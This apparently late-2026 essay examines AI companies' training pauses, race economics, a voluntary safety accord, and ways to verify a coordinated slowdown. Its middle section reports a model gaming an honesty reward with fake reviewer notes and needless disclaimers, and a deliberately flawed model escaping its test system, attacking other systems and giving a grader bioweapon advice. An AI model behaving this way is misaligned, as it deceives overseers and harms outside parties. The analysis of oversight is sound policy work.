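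The only dollar estimates come from experts cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, and cover only the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion (Liu 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*), or about $74 million a day, so even the higher estimate is about five hours' revenue. Anthropic's 150 engineers were probably not a large expense either. If each costs $1 million a year, three months of their time cost about $38 million, or roughly five hours' revenue at the rate Anthropic had reached by the end of July.

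The competitive cost could be far larger. Gan estimates that a month's delay costs a racing company about 2.75% of what it stands to gain. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, a two-week delay would cost about $18 billion. OpenAI paused only part of its work, so its loss must have been smaller, but nobody outside the company knows whether it was $10 billion or almost nothing. OpenAI made a serious sacrifice if the pause delayed a major release by two weeks, but it gave up very little if its engineers had other useful work to do and the release date didn't move.

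### What the companies did without being forced

The pauses are evidence that companies will accept some delay for safety. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI's framework committed it to halting work on a Critical model until its safeguards were good enough, and on 7 August the company decided that Astra might be Critical. It then kept many Astra jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI partly kept its commitment, since Astra jobs that already met the new standard continued.

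Anthropic's earlier changes show that a company sometimes acts without a public scandal. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and fixed the exercises that had taught it this behavior. During the April freeze, staff found problems in more than 10% of the training environments, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

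To learn what such faults can do, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 of the faulty environments. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its test system and attacked other systems, and it gave a grader advice on building biological weapons in order to satisfy it. None of the public models that Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. This suggests the repairs made its products safer, though the experiment deliberately concentrated faults that would normally make up a small part of training.

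The repairs also had a commercial use. A model that learns to cheat on a programming exercise may give a customer code that passes the tests but doesn't work. In the adapted race model, these repairs are safety work with a high b, which means they make the product more attractive, so even a company in a close race has a reason to do them.

The engineers' move in April fits the same pattern. By Anthropic's account, it happened in early April, well before the July incidents, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* described it as still under way when Anthropic announced its pauses. The engineers mainly protected the company's models and its customers' data from theft. Anthropic later admitted that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", and it was during such tests that its models broke into outsiders' systems.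 This one oversight may have been bad luck, but economists would expect a company to protect its own property and customers before strangers.

Pressure from employees probably helped too. Four senior people who had worked on ethics or safety had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the shortage of skilled staff, which usually drives up pay for capability work, meant that carrying on would have hurt OpenAI more than slowing down.

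The companies also knew that the government might step in. In the two months before the staff letter, the Trump administration had restricted several frontier models. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. No law required the August pauses, but a company that had just lost several weeks of sales had good reason to fix its problems before officials intervened again.

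### Signs of a race

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the dates suggest that the breach mattered more than that. In late July, more than a week before OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, Altman had already said that the breach forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the first break-ins, and that executives had dismissed them. Managers can ignore a warning without consequence for the company if nothing goes wrong, but the danger was much harder to dismiss after a public break-in.

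Neither company came close to stopping. OpenAI continued its smaller training runs, other research and all its product work. Anthropic set aside some training environments and used the rest. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a better model. The race models would predict this behavior if customers and staff had started to reward visible caution but still wanted the most capable model.

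The two companies' pauses also overlapped, and since both lost two weeks, neither gained much on the other. A much harder test would be a long pause by one company while the other kept training at full speed. Google, Meta and xAI could have used August to catch up, but a few weeks were unlikely to be enough, and in November OpenAI and Anthropic still had the two strongest models.

For most of August, OpenAI may not have known that Anthropic had slowed down. On 14 August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Some of its training had probably already stopped by then, but it didn't say so until the end of the month. Both can be true because a company can set aside risky exercises and keep training the model on safer ones. But a rival can't respond to restraint it doesn't know about, and in Fudenberg and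 Koh's model, pacing lasts at moderate levels of danger only if each company can soon tell what the other is doing.

OpenAI's pause was public but no easier to check. Liu reported that some people online wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. They had no evidence that this had happened at OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell a failed run from a cautious pause.

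Both companies' leaders then asked for a rule that would bind everyone. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wanted tools for coordinating the pace between companies and countries, and Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. Anthropic had first called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, before the breach, so the idea was not just a reaction to bad publicity. The shopkeepers who both wanted Sundays off would have asked for much the same thing, because each could close for an hour alone but neither would close all day unless the other had to.

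### Whether slowing down suits the companies

A company that asks for a slowdown might simply want to spend less. Albergotti argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. OpenAI's accounts show why a company might agree. Liu reports that OpenAI lost $12.3 billion from operations in the second quarter on revenue of $6.7 billion, so it spent about $19 billion. If a shared limit let it cut that spending by 25% without losing any sales, its loss would fall to about $7.6 billion.

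This motive would make the companies' appeals weaker evidence of sacrifice, but it wouldn't make a common limit a bad idea. The motive also supports part of the structural argument, because a company that would be richer if everyone slowed down, and still spends $19 billion in a quarter, must think it would lose even more by slowing down alone. OpenAI's delayed listing is also hard to interpret. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", and a private company does face less pressure from shareholders. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it could delay the listing without having to give up the money.

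Critics were already saying before the pauses that rules would protect incumbents. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the staff letter, responded in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious. His first-hand knowledge is some evidence of sincerity, but it covers only the signatories he knows, and sincere people can still support a rule that happens to help their employer. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, so the company had some influence over what its employees were asking for.

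Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on how legislators write it. If embedded evaluators cost a company $6 million a year, that would be about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue but 6% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. The requirement would favour large companies unless small ones were exempt.

A speed limit could preserve a leader's advantage or erode it. Suppose the leader scores 174 on a capability index, a follower scores 160, and both normally gain 14 points a year. A law that held every company to 7 points a year would preserve the leader's 14-point advantage indefinitely. If the law slowed only the company at the frontier, the follower would catch up in two years, when both scored 188. A leader that asked for the second kind of law would be giving up a valuable lead.

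Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. In his second essay he opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further on safety, and he wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Those positions would expose Anthropic to more rules and lawsuits, so they count against the theory that it supports regulation only to protect itself. He also claims that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

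### What followed the accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

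The accord contains no speed limit and no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. Both descriptions are fair. The layers could catch a company that neglects its own safeguards, but a company with excellent safeguards could comply fully and still train its next model as fast as it liked. Gan's model suggests that audits of this kind don't slow a race.

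AI progress didn't visibly slow. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. Epoch AI had found in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would have risen by a little over two points in two months, but it rose by five. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

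These scores are consistent with the summer pauses being genuine. Companies decide how to train a model long before customers see it, then have to test it, add safeguards and prepare it for release. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at around the time it disclosed its pause, some people saw a contradiction. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* explained that the model had probably finished training well before, and that Anthropic had spent the last few weeks clearing it for release. Altman made a similar point in August, saying that he still expected new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

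The pauses were also too short to show up in the index. At 14 points a year, the index rises about half a point in two weeks. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work for two weeks, which it didn't, the difference would have been a tenth of the gap between the last two records. Two scores are also too few to establish a new trend, since records tend to come in jumps. The November results do show that whatever the companies had been doing since the summer hadn't yet slowed progress in the models reaching customers.

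Amodei might not see a conflict between fast releases and his first essay, where he wrote that progress would "still seem fast". By pacing he means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also thinks of pacing as enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, with no fixed delay. This definition is sensible, but a company that both sets the standard and decides when it has met it can claim that almost any release keeps its promise to pace. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

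### How rivals could check a slowdown

Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators, makes it harder for a company to break a promise in secret. He compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Evaluators who watch training as it happens could report a breach within weeks, well before it shows in a new model. But rivals have to trust the evaluators, whose contracts may limit what they can publish. Evaluators also don't change what a company earns by being first, and if no company has promised to slow down, they can only report that all of them are moving fast.

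Companies could also publish measurements of their training, as OpenAI did in November with its models' perplexity losses. A company that can see a rival's progress has less reason to rush for fear of a hidden lead. But rivals can't tell whether a company has left out its best model unless an evaluator checks. Perplexity loss also misses a lot, because reinforcement learning, which both companies paused in the summer, can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

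If the law limited how fast companies could advance AI capabilities, none would gain by trying to go faster, and none would have to worry that a rival would. But that rate is hard to define and measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting the computing power that goes into capability work. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 left for capability work.

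Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that hid capability work in its safety share would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. The same sharing that discourages companies from funding safety research would therefore discourage them from cheating. But researchers might avoid testing their best systems for fear of revealing how those systems work, so the group suggests starting with a share of about 5% and letting companies keep some secrets.

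Companies could try to evade the customer share as well. A company could hire an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own models, count this as serving a customer, and buy the data back. AI Futures Project would ban such purchases and any training on customers' data, and would place auditors inside the companies to enforce the bans.

The group also considers two other limits. One would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training, which would slow self-improvement most when progress was fastest. The other would cap each company's estimated risk of causing a catastrophe. The cap fits the goal best, because a company could go faster by becoming safer, but it depends on estimates that experts dispute and companies would try to influence. AI Futures Project's example is a cap of 1% a month. If three companies each ran that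 risk, and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%.

| Device | Incentive it changes | How rivals could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Makes secret cheating harder | Through the evaluators' reports |
| Published training measures | Reduces the fear of a hidden lead | Directly, if the figures are honest and complete |
| Limit on computing power for capability work | Removes the reward for exceeding the limit | Through auditors who track how companies use their chips |
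| Published safety research | Removes the private gain from disguised capability work | Directly, by reading the results and code |
| Only older models for AI research | Reduces the gain from using a new model to build the next | Through auditors who classify what each model is doing |
| Cap on estimated risk | Rewards lower risk, whatever the speed | Only by trusting the assessors' judgment |

By early December, companies had begun to try only the first two, which they can adopt without the government's help, on a small scale. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had signed its agreements with four outside groups. Antitrust law makes a shared limit harder to arrange privately, and Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination will need government support.

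A limit in the United States wouldn't bind Chinese developers, which is the usual objection to having one. AI Futures Project replies that it would still slow them down, because they learn partly by copying the outputs of American models and could also steal American methods. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. The reply is reasonable as long as Chinese companies are behind. As they get closer to the frontier, they depend less on American models, and a slowdown in the United States would increasingly need China's agreement.
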